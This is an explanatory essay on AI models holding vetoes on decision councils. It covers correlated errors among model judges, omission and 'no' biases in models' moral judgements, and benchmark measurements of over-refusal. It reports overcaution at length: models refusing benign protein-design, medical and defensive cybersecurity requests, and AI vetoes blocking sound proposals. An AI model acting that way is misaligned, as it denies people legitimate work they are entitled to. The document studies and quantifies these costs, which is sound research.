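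Marshall, Kurvers, Krause and Wolf (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, which applies signal detection theory to group decisions. They found that majority voting is often not the best rule when the two kinds of error differ, and that a suitable quorum can replace it. If reviewers are independent and the quorum is a fixed share of the group, set between their false-block rate (here 5%) and their catch rate (here 80%), both errors shrink towards zero as the group grows. A single veto is a smaller share of a larger group, so it eventually falls below 5%.

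A hierarchy accepts the same proposals as a committee that requires unanimity, provided that the members' error rates stay the same, but its members have fewer proposals to review. If the company's board goes first, the AI reviews only the 968 proposals that the board approves. If the AI goes first, it blocks 65 and the board reviews the other 935. Both orders accept the same proposals, so the company can save its directors' time by putting the AI first.

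### A test on mutual funds

Csaszar tested the predictions of Sah and Stiglitz on 609 mutual funds, which together made about 153,000 decisions to buy stocks between late 2004 and early 2007. Because funds must disclose what they own, a researcher can see which stocks a fund bought and which it passed over, and can check how both performed in the next quarter.

Csaszar used descriptions by the research firm Morningstar to sort the funds into three groups. A single manager ran 324 of them. In 233, several managers had to agree on each purchase, so each had a veto. In the other 52, several managers each bought stocks independently. He counted passing over a stock that did well as an omission error, and buying one that did badly as a commission error. To compare funds that chose from different stocks, he measured each against 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the stocks it might have bought.

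All three predictions held. Funds with independent managers bought 30% to 50% more stocks than funds that required agreement, and they made fewer omission errors and more commission errors. On average, single-manager funds fell between the other two groups, but their differences from the funds that required agreement were not statistically significant.

The effects were small. Structure and the other factors in Csaszar's analysis together explained less than 3% of the variation in omission errors, which is unsurprising given how unpredictable stock prices are. He also did not assign funds to structures at random, so better or more cautious managers may have preferred one structure. When Morningstar named several managers without explaining how they decided, he assumed that they had to agree, which probably put some funds in the wrong group. Still, the study is useful evidence that vetoes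 change the mix of errors in real organisations, where conversations between managers and office politics might have hidden the effect. Csaszar also notes that structure could change both kinds of error without changing a fund's financial return, as one would expect if a veto makes an organisation stricter but no better informed.

### Models that share their mistakes

The any-veto formulas overstate how many extra harms a second reviewer stops if it tends to miss the same harmful proposals as the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *m* of harmful proposals, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The share that both miss is *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*). In the company's case, the second AI stops 1.28 × (1 − *ρ*) extra harms a year, which falls from 1.28 with independent misses to 0.77 with a correlation of 0.4. If the false blocks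 remain independent, the number of sound proposals blocked per extra harm stopped rises from 36 to 59.

Copies of one model make very similar errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two answers, sampled each model several times with some randomness, and took the majority verdict. On a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs, the correlation between a model's errors across repeated samples was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

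If the misses of an AI reviewer's copies were as closely correlated as those of the Qwen3 copies, giving a second copy a veto would stop about one extra harm every 16 years. Some models therefore come close to the case in veto player theory where three copies restrict a council no more than one does. Copies of other models differ enough that adding them stops more harms but also blocks more good proposals.

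Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

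effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation).

For *k* = 9 models, the result is about 2.2. Adding more models at that correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The same measure was 5.8 for human annotators, so their errors also overlapped, but less.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Giving each model a veto would not have helped with any of those 51. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Kohli found that, across three sets of questions, differences in difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved. The models may also have given defensible answers to some ambiguous pairs.

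The most accurate models may be the least independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had neither in common.

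Models probably make similar errors partly because developers train them on much of the same text, with similar methods. Developers may also write similar refusal policies, which would give models the same blind spots and false alarms. Reviewers can also pick up errors from each other in discussion, but the models in these studies answered separately.

AI reviewers with similar judgement can reject the same good proposals as well as miss the same harms. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. A proposer who takes a blocked proposal to another council with a different AI reviewer may well meet the same objection.

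### A minority veto among 14 judges

In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had labelled part of the feedback as valid or invalid, and about 7.5% of it was invalid. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

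A majority vote caught only 19.2% of invalid feedback. The researchers then tried a "minority veto", which let any 4 of the 14 judges reject an item. This caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. They chose four because that threshold was the most accurate on the expert-labelled feedback, so an organisation would need its own labelled examples to choose a quorum this way.

Letting a single judge block would have caught more invalid items but also blocked many more valid ones. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of invalid items, so a quorum of one could catch at most 74%. Only 58% of the valid items got a correct verdict from all 14, so that rule could have blocked up to 42% of them. If 14 judges had erred independently, with each catching 20% of invalid items and wrongly blocking 4% of valid ones, a quorum of one would have caught 96% and blocked 44%. Those individual rates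 only roughly approximate the judges' own, but the comparison suggests that the models shared their misses much more than their false alarms. That pattern limits how many more invalid items a council can catch by giving each model a veto, while increasing the number of valid items it blocks.

Gemini 2.5 Pro by itself caught 53.5% of the invalid items, far more than the minority veto did, mainly because it was stricter. It also rejected 16.2% of the valid items. In the bell-curve model, its *d′* is about 1.1 and the minority veto's is about 1.2, so the 14 judges together were barely better than Gemini at telling good feedback from bad.

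Unusable replies also acted as vetoes in the experiment. Nearly 10% of the judges' outputs had missing or mismatched fields. The majority rule needed eight judges to call an item valid, so a missing reply had the same effect as an objection. The rule's estimates of how much of a model's feedback was valid were off by up to 14.8 percentage points, which fell to 4.8 after the researchers repaired most of the missing replies. The minority veto counted only explicit objections, so missing replies hardly affected it.

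These judges were too lenient, whereas a conservative AI voter is supposed to be too strict. The same model could refuse anything that resembles a dangerous request and still approve flawed work that looks harmless. An organisation should therefore measure both error rates on the kind of proposal it receives.

### Giving three judges a veto each

The closest measurement of an any-veto rule is in *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026). Zhou and Lin had three small open-weight models judge, from memory, a mixture of true claims and claims with an altered number or name. They compared a majority rule with a rule that required all three models to accept a claim, which gives each model a veto.

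| What the researchers altered | Rule for accepting a claim | False claims caught | True claims blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Two of three accept | 57.3% | 41.9% |
| Numbers | All three accept | 79.9% | 72.7% |
| Names | Two of three accept | 88.1% | 36.1% |
| Names | All three accept | 96.5% | 60.6% |

Individual vetoes caught more false claims but blocked most of the true ones. Half of these claims were false. At the company's mix of 49 sound proposals to each harmful one, moving from a majority to individual vetoes would have blocked about 67 more true claims for each additional altered number it caught, and over 140 more for each additional altered name.

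The judges also tended to miss the same claims. The correlations between their misses were 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. Zhou and Lin looked separately at the altered claims that GPT-4o, a stronger model, could detect, to check that the judges didn't agree only because some claims were too hard for any model. Even then, all three judges accepted a false claim 3 times as often as independent errors would predict for numbers, and 18 times as often for names. Larger models had the same problem, with three models of 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepting 21 of 190 false scientific claims.

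Giving the judges better evidence worked where adding vetoes had not. When Zhou and Lin gave the three small judges a trusted reference for each claim, a majority vote accepted every true claim and rejected every altered one. This was an easy test, because each reference directly contradicted the altered detail. On the scientific claims, giving the small judges full abstracts eliminated their unanimous errors, but their misses were still somewhat correlated.

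The quality of the evidence also mattered. In a further test on scientific claims, Zhou and Lin replaced the trusted references with sentences from a simple keyword search and asked the judges to recheck the claims they had accepted from memory. The share of false claims accepted fell from 21% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 60% to about 30%. A council that gives its AI reviewer poor documents may therefore get a very strict veto holder, even if training has not made the model especially cautious.

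References can also distract a reviewer from errors it would otherwise notice. The judges accepted 1.3% of false, self-contradictory claims when they worked from memory, but 13.8% when they had a reference for every claim.

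## Why AI voters may favour inaction

A strict reviewer blocks a proposal because the evidence of harm exceeds its threshold. A voter may also block a proposal because it prefers the status quo or inaction, whatever the evidence. Psychologists have documented both preferences in people. Language models often favour inaction too, sometimes more strongly than people do. The strength of this preference varies greatly between models, and part of it is only a tendency to answer "no". The wording of a motion can therefore determine whether an AI member blocks it.

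### Status quo bias and omission bias in people

Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is already in place. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a set of imaginary decisions, including a choice between four ways of splitting a budget. When all four were presented neutrally, 18% of students chose a 70–30 split. When students were told that this split was already in place, 52% chose it. Only 28 and 48 students answered these two versions, and most options gained less from being the status quo. Across all the questions, an option that would attract a share *n* of people when presented neutrally attracted about 0.17 + 0.83*n* as the status quo. At that rate, if two options were equally popular, 59% of people would choose the existing one, and an option with 10% support would rise to 25% as the status quo.

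In *Revisiting the status quo bias* (2021), Xiao, Piara and colleagues repeated four of the questions with more than 600 Americans. They found the bias again in the questions about budgets, investments and jobs, but not in the one about the colour of a car.

Omission bias makes people judge harm from acting more severely than equal or greater harm from not acting. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes a 1990 study in which Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine risk below 10 in 10,000. Most people set their limit well below 9 in 10,000, and the average limit in this reluctant group was about 5. Some would accept no risk at all. *Reluctance to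 Vaccinate* (Ritov, Baron and Sunstein, 2012) reports that people were even more reluctant when the vaccine endangered only a "risk group" that no available test could identify, although the overall risk was the same.

People who decide for others may be less biased towards inaction. Scientific American describes an online study in which 2,400 people imagined a flu with a 10% chance of death and a vaccine with a 5% chance. Those playing a parent, a doctor or a medical director chose the vaccine more often than those deciding for themselves.

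Status quo bias and omission bias usually favour the same choice, because keeping an existing arrangement usually takes no action. They conflict when keeping it requires action, as when a supplier's contract expires unless the council votes to renew it. Status quo bias then favours renewal, while omission bias favours letting the contract lapse. Ritov and Baron found that people tended to give up the existing arrangement when keeping it required action, so omission bias explained much of what had looked like attachment to the status quo. Their 1994 experiments also found some attachment to the status quo itself.

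### When waiting is the better choice

Preferring not to act is often sensible, because switching can be expensive and people usually know more about an arrangement they have lived with than about its replacement. Xiao and colleagues discuss both reasons, but note that Samuelson and Zeckhauser found status quo bias even in questions that ruled out switching costs.

Waiting also has value when a decision is hard to undo. Suppose a change has a 60% chance of gaining a council 10 points and a 40% chance of losing it 10. Approving it now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. If waiting a month loses the council 1 point but reveals whether the change would help, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 points on average, so the council should wait.

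If the council could instead reverse a harmful change after a month, for a total loss of only 1 point, approving at once would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6 points, so the council should act. A voter with a justified preference for reversible choices would wait in the earlier case but approve in this one, while a voter with a strong omission bias would wait in both.

A bias can be useful if it suits the decisions a council faces. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* proposes judging a model's biases by how well they work in practice, instead of assuming that all of them should be removed.

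### Asking whether to start and whether to stop

A voter who opposes an action may just prefer the outcome of not acting, so a single vote against action doesn't show omission bias. Researchers therefore ask about the same action twice, once when it won't happen unless someone starts it and once when it will happen unless someone stops it. In an example from *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), a driver has hit a deer, which is lying in the road in pain, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In one version the friend will kill the deer only if the driver says to, and in the other the friend will kill it unless the driver objects.

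| Have the friend kill the deer? | Stop the friend from killing the deer? | What the two answers favour |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A quick death for the deer |
| No | Yes | Letting the deer live |
| No | No | Not acting (omission bias) |
| Yes | Yes | Acting (action bias) |

Answering "no" to both versions of the question leaves the deer alive in one and dead in the other, so no view about the deer can explain both answers. A preference for inaction could explain them, but so could a tendency to say "no". To distinguish these explanations, a researcher also has to ask questions in which "yes" means doing nothing, such as "Will you let your friend continue?"

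### Models compared with people

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models prefer inaction and lean towards answering "no". In the first of its four studies, 285 Americans and several models answered 22 questions. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Thirteen of the questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices, and the models favoured inaction in these more strongly than people did.

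The other nine questions set self-interest against the good of a group. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it required action or inaction. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required inaction.

Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, found the same preference for inaction and lean towards "no" in the models. One study used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate and when asked whether to stay in the meeting. 404 Media reports that the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

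The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan reports that the version trained as a chatbot had both biases, while the version without this training and one trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. This suggests that chatbot training can create the biases, at least in one family of models. But chatbot training covers much more than refusals, so the study doesn't show that refusal training was responsible. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that asking people to rate a model's answers is not enough to detect the biases. A rater who sees only one answer at a time can't notice that it contradicts another.

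### The OMIT benchmark

Lee and colleagues ran the start-and-stop test on a much larger set of questions. They took 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an earlier collection and had GPT-5 rewrite them as pairs. Another model answered each pair from the standpoint of each of five moral philosophies, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. The researchers kept the 218 pairs on which at least one philosophy consistently favoured one outcome and at least one consistently favoured the other. They told the tested models not to refuse and left out unusable replies, so a refusal did not count as a "no".

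| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

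The larger model showed less omission bias in all three families, but three pairs are too few to show a general rule. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias of the eight and by far the most action bias. Among five more models, GPT-4o answered "no" to both 6% of the time, Grok 4.3 12%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 18%, DeepSeek Chat 22% and GLM-4.6 25%. Grok 4.3 also answered "yes" to both 15% of the time, so its answers to these questions favoured intervening slightly more than leaving things alone.

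Omission bias depends on the questions as well as the model. GPT-4o showed little omission bias here, although it was one of the models in Cheung and colleagues' research. Lee and colleagues also chose unusually contested dilemmas, on which the eight models averaged 30%, compared with 17% on a random sample of all the usable pairs.

The researchers then tried four prompts that might reduce the bias. The next table shows averages for the same eight models.

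| Instruction to the model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Give a tentative answer, argue against it, then answer | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Give a tentative answer, imagine the default reversed, then answer | 57% | 1% | 42% |

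Thinking step by step halved the omission bias but more than doubled the action bias. Prompts that asked for a tentative answer made omission bias worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model facing a hard choice often settles on inaction first, then reasons to justify it. If they are right, a council shouldn't ask its AI member for a view before the discussion.

Telling the models to think step by step was the only prompt that reduced omission bias in all eight. When the Llama models were prompted to state a principle first, omission bias fell from 11% to 1% in the larger model but rose from 49% to 90% in the smaller one.

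### A lean towards a word or a verdict

In every OMIT pair, answering "no" means doing nothing, so the benchmark can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

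A model that answers "no" is choosing a word, a position on the page (often the second option) and a verdict on the question. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured these effects separately in ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. To separate them, Huang asked both whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, swapped the order of "yes" and "no", and replaced the two words with neutral labels such as A and B. Each effect is scored from −1 to 1. A model that said "no" to both the approval and the opposition question would score −1 on the yes-or-no test.

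Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, scored −0.91 when "yes" came first. A bias towards the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a bias towards the second option for −0.21. When "no" came first, the two biases worked in opposite directions, which implies a score of −0.49. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear tendency to reject what the question asked, so some of its 18% on OMIT may also come from its bias towards the word "no".

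Several newer models leaned the other way, towards the affirmative verdict. Such a model tends to answer that it approves when asked whether it approves, and that it opposes when asked whether it opposes. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning scored −0.08 on the yes-or-no test, which is not clearly different from zero, but its affirmative lean was 0.42 with neutral labels. A pull towards the word "no" may have hidden this lean in the yes-or-no test. Claude Sonnet 5's affirmative lean was 0.26 in one configuration and 0.32 in another.

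Reasoning reduced some of these effects. Sonnet 4.5's score moved from −0.91 to about −0.21, and Luna's affirmative lean fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as Huang requested more effort. But models don't always reason when asked to. On a low-effort setting, Sonnet 5 did no reasoning in 99% of trials.

Wording mattered most when a model was nearly undecided. Huang had models rate each course of action on graded scales, which gave a stance *t* between −1 and 1, and then fitted the formula

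probability of favouring the action = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(*t* ± *m*)/*s*)).

Here *m* is the effect of the wording, added when the wording favours the action and subtracted when it goes against it. A smaller *s* means the model's choices follow its stance more consistently. If *m* and *s* are both 0.2, an undecided model (*t* = 0) favours the action 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. For a model that strongly supports the action (*t* = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%. A model can therefore pass a test of easy cases and still be very sensitive to wording in close ones.

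### Which side the veto protects

Suppose a council wants to change suppliers. It could vote on a motion to approve the new contract, or let the contract start on Monday unless a motion to halt it passes. If either motion needs the AI's approval, an AI that votes "no" blocks the new contract in the first case and lets it start in the second. A veto holder with omission bias therefore preserves the default, which may be the riskier option.

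The effect of a bias depends on both the default and the wording. The table shows this for three models that have no view about the change itself.

| Question to the AI | If nobody acts | Model that favours "no" | Model that favours inaction | Model that favours the affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shall we start the change? | No change | No change | No change | Change |
| Shall we keep things as they are? | No change | Change | No change | No change |
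| Shall we halt the change? | Change | Change | Change | No change |
| Shall we let the change go ahead? | Change | No change | Change | Change |

The first and third questions together make up the ordinary start-and-stop test. The first two models look identical on that test but differ on the other two questions.

Suppose the AI in the example company is undecided about 50 of the year's proposals and has the values of *m* and *s* given above, with a lean towards "no". If the board asks it to approve each one, about 13 go ahead. If the board asks it to halt each one, about 37 go ahead. The person who drafts the motions could therefore change the outcome of more than 20 proposals a year through wording alone. This calculation assumes that a model's leans in moral dilemmas carry over to business decisions, which these experiments did not test.

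### Refusal is a separate property

Refusal training and omission bias can push a model's vote in opposite directions. Suppose a laboratory will begin a dangerous experiment tomorrow unless its safety council halts it. A model trained to avoid helping with dangerous work has a reason to vote for the halt, while a model with omission bias leans against it because halting is an action. When the motion is to approve the experiment, both tendencies favour a "no", so a council that votes only on approvals could not tell from the votes which tendency was responsible.

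The OMIT results also suggest that refusal and omission bias vary independently. All eight models had some training as chat assistants, but their omission bias ranged from 6% to 55% in a test that told them not to refuse. A model may object to a type of act, for example by rejecting any proposal that mentions explosives, yet be willing to intervene in other matters. A model that rarely refuses acceptable requests may still have omission bias.

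An organisation should therefore test the model it plans to use. It could take proposals its members struggled to agree on, put each to the model in all four wordings with the same reasoning setting as in real votes, and count how often the model's preferred outcome changes. It should also vary how easily the council could reverse the decision, since a model with good judgement should be more willing to act when the action can be undone.

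Letting the model answer in its own words avoids some of the problem. Huang asked models to state a decision in free text and had two other models, from different families, classify it. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of about 23,000 replies, and they never classified the same reply as supporting opposite courses of action. The decisions also correlated strongly with the models' graded ratings (typically 0.87). A council that used this method could refer the few unclear replies to a person instead of counting them as vetoes. It would still need to check for omission bias, which can affect a decision in any format.

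## What needless refusals cost

A model that refuses too often in chat may also block sound proposals on a council, where each mistake usually does more harm. Researchers have measured how often models refuse acceptable requests in several fields. Evidence on the harm done by wrong vetoes comes mostly from human institutions, especially drug regulators, and from economic theory.

### Measuring over-refusal

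Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model requests it should accept and counting how many it refuses. XSTest, an early benchmark, used 250 safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones, and OR-Bench later used 80,000. Researchers still use both. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, a second model labelled each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate was the share labelled as either kind of refusal.

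A low over-refusal rate, like a high catch rate, is weak evidence of good judgement by itself, because a model that accepted every request would score 0%. Researchers also need to know how the model handles requests it should refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested both with 141 prompts about designing proteins. The prompts form 47 sets of three, and each set combines one task with three different target proteins. The benign version uses an ordinary human protein. The borderline version uses one from a pathogen that requires high containment or that the World Health Organization treats as a priority. The dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens.

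In May 2026, the researchers gave each prompt to 19 models five times, and a panel of other models classified the replies. Excluding Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which the researchers added later, the models refused an average of 20.0% of benign prompts, 33.6% of borderline ones and 41.8% of dual-use ones. The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse, because they ask for help making something more harmful and have no medical or defensive purpose. The table shows seven of the models.

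| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | "Should refuse" refused | *J* (dual-use) | *J* ("should refuse") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
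| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each refused more than half of the benign prompts. GPT-5.5 refused benign prompts more often than borderline ones. So did three models that rarely refused, but for them the difference was at most 1.2 percentage points.

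The last two columns show Youden's *J*, which is the catch rate minus the false-block rate. A model that refuses harmful and acceptable requests equally often scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Kimi refused the most prompts overall but barely distinguished between the tiers. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusals but had the highest *J*. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.6 but no more dual-use prompts, because Opus 4.6 already refused them all.

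*J* depends on which requests count as harmful. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so refusing one may be a mistake. Gemini looks like a poor judge if the dual-use prompts count as harmful, but an excellent one if only the 15 "should refuse" prompts do.

*J* also gives both error rates equal weight, which may not suit a council. Suppose the example company, with its 20 harmful and 980 sound proposals a year, could choose between two reviewers, one with the benign and dual-use rates of Opus 4.6 and one with those of Grok. The Opus-like reviewer would stop 3.7 more harmful proposals a year but block 297 more sound ones, or 81 for each extra harmful proposal stopped. If missing a harmful proposal were 100 times as bad as blocking a sound one, the company should choose the Opus-like reviewer despite its lower *J*.

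### Refusal rates in other fields

Cybersecurity has a similar problem, because defenders need to discuss the same techniques as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a competition. The models refused 12.2% of all requests, including 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack.

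Stating that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the mention, the first rate fell to 13.7%. The three models dated from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. Still, a council should check whether a note such as "the safety team has approved this" makes its AI member more likely to refuse. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that models should weigh a request's defensive benefit against its offensive risk instead of refusing whole topics.

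*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) found that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 99.4% of rare-disease cases. GPT-5 and two older Claude models each refused at most 0.4% of either set. Most of the licensing questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong were answered correctly by all three other models. Anthropic later cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

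Other medical tests found few refusals. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Fable 5 refused 0.5% of mental health conversations and Claude Opus 5 refused 1.6%, while the other models refused none. *HealMed* (2026) checked four models for refusals on medical questions in nine languages and found rates between 0% and 0.44%. An organisation therefore can't assume that a model's refusal rate in one part of medicine will hold in another.

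A model that refuses more harmless requests is not necessarily safer. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), 72 models controlling a healthcare robot refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions. The models that refused more of these were no less likely to carry out harmful ones. OR-Bench had found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless requests, so the relationship may depend on the task.

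Almost all of these studies measured whether a model would help with a task, not how it would vote on someone else's proposal. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) is closer to a council's work because its models check treatment recommendations for cancer patients. It defines over-refusal as failing to give the verdict "partially supported" when a recommendation deserves it. That definition groups verdicts that are too strict with verdicts that are too lenient, and a council would need to count these separately.

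### From a refused answer to a vetoed proposal

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user can reword it or ask another model. Fable 5 refused to explain cell membranes or hay fever when it launched in June 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a Chinese report on tests by The Verge. The system passed such questions to the older Opus 4.8, which could answer nearly all of them, so users lost little.

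The same refusal does far more harm when no other model takes over. Okonkwo and colleagues used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API and found no sign that another model took over in any of 1,945 refusals. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of an automated research process ends it. If each of five steps had an independent 20% chance of refusal, 33% of runs would finish.

A vetoed proposal is lost to everyone it would have helped, including people who never dealt with the AI. Large projects may need several votes, such as those on a plan, a budget and a contract. If an AI wrongly blocks 5% of sound proposals at each of four votes, and its errors are independent, it will stop about 19% of sound projects.

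### Rejected, delayed, appealed and never made

A wrong veto can destroy a proposal's whole value or only delay it, and appealing it takes work. People may also stop making proposals they expect the AI to block.

In the company example, the AI's veto blocks about 48 more sound proposals a year. Suppose each would have been worth $100,000 over five years, and the proposers appeal every block, with each appeal taking $4,000 of staff time. Half the appeals succeed after three months. The company loses $2.4 million from the 24 proposals that stay blocked, about $120,000 from the delay to the other 24, and $192,000 in staff time on the appeals.

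Suppose staff also withhold 50 sound proposals a year because they expect a block. About 47 of these would have passed even with the AI on the council, so the company loses another $4.7 million, almost twice the loss from failed appeals. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the largest loss could come from proposals the council never sees. Some staff might instead try to avoid the AI's review.

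The number of proposals lost depends on how concentrated the blocks are in particular subjects. In RefusalBench, the four Claude models together refused 10.1% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% of benign prompts about designing enzymes. If a council's AI blocked proposals at those rates, an employee would prepare an enzyme proposal only if approval were worth more than six times the effort. For structure prediction, 1.1 times the effort would be enough. A model with a modest average false-block rate could therefore end almost all work on one subject.

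Discouragement also has a benefit, because an accurate veto deters harmful proposals. The company's council blocks 92% of harmful proposals and 6.9% of sound ones, so people who know their proposal is harmful have much more reason to give up. People who don't know will respond to how often the AI blocks proposals like theirs.

### Why councils undercount wrong vetoes

People can usually see the damage when a council approves a harmful proposal, but nobody finds out what a sound proposal would have achieved had the council not blocked it. Proposals that nobody made leave no record.

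A veto holder can become stricter over time if its needless refusals go unnoticed. When the company reviews the AI's mistakes each year, it may find one or two harmful proposals that the AI approved and none of the 48 extra sound ones it blocked. Correcting only the mistakes it finds would always mean making the AI block more readily.

Regulators face the same incentive. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a column published by the free-market foundation FEE, argues that newspapers write about the identifiable victims of a bad drug approval, while people who die for lack of a good drug lie in an "invisible graveyard". AI safety tests can similarly overlook the harm of refusing. Campbell and colleagues note that many of them measure whether models help with dangerous tasks and count every refusal as a success.

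### Drug approval

Drug regulators have had to decide how many good drugs they will lose to keep out bad ones. A clinical trial is usually designed so that an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing and an effective one has about an 80% chance. This gives a catch rate of 97.5% and a false-block rate of about 20%.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should use the same 2.5% significance threshold for every disease. They used data on how much harm each disease does to estimate the harm from approving an ineffective drug with side effects and from rejecting an effective one. They then chose the trial size and passing score with the lowest expected harm.

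For pancreatic cancer, the optimal chance of approving an ineffective drug was 27.9%, about 11 times the standard. Patients with the most advanced form had a five-year survival rate of about 1%, so they had little to lose by trying a drug that might not work. The optimal chance was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%, which is stricter than the standard. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

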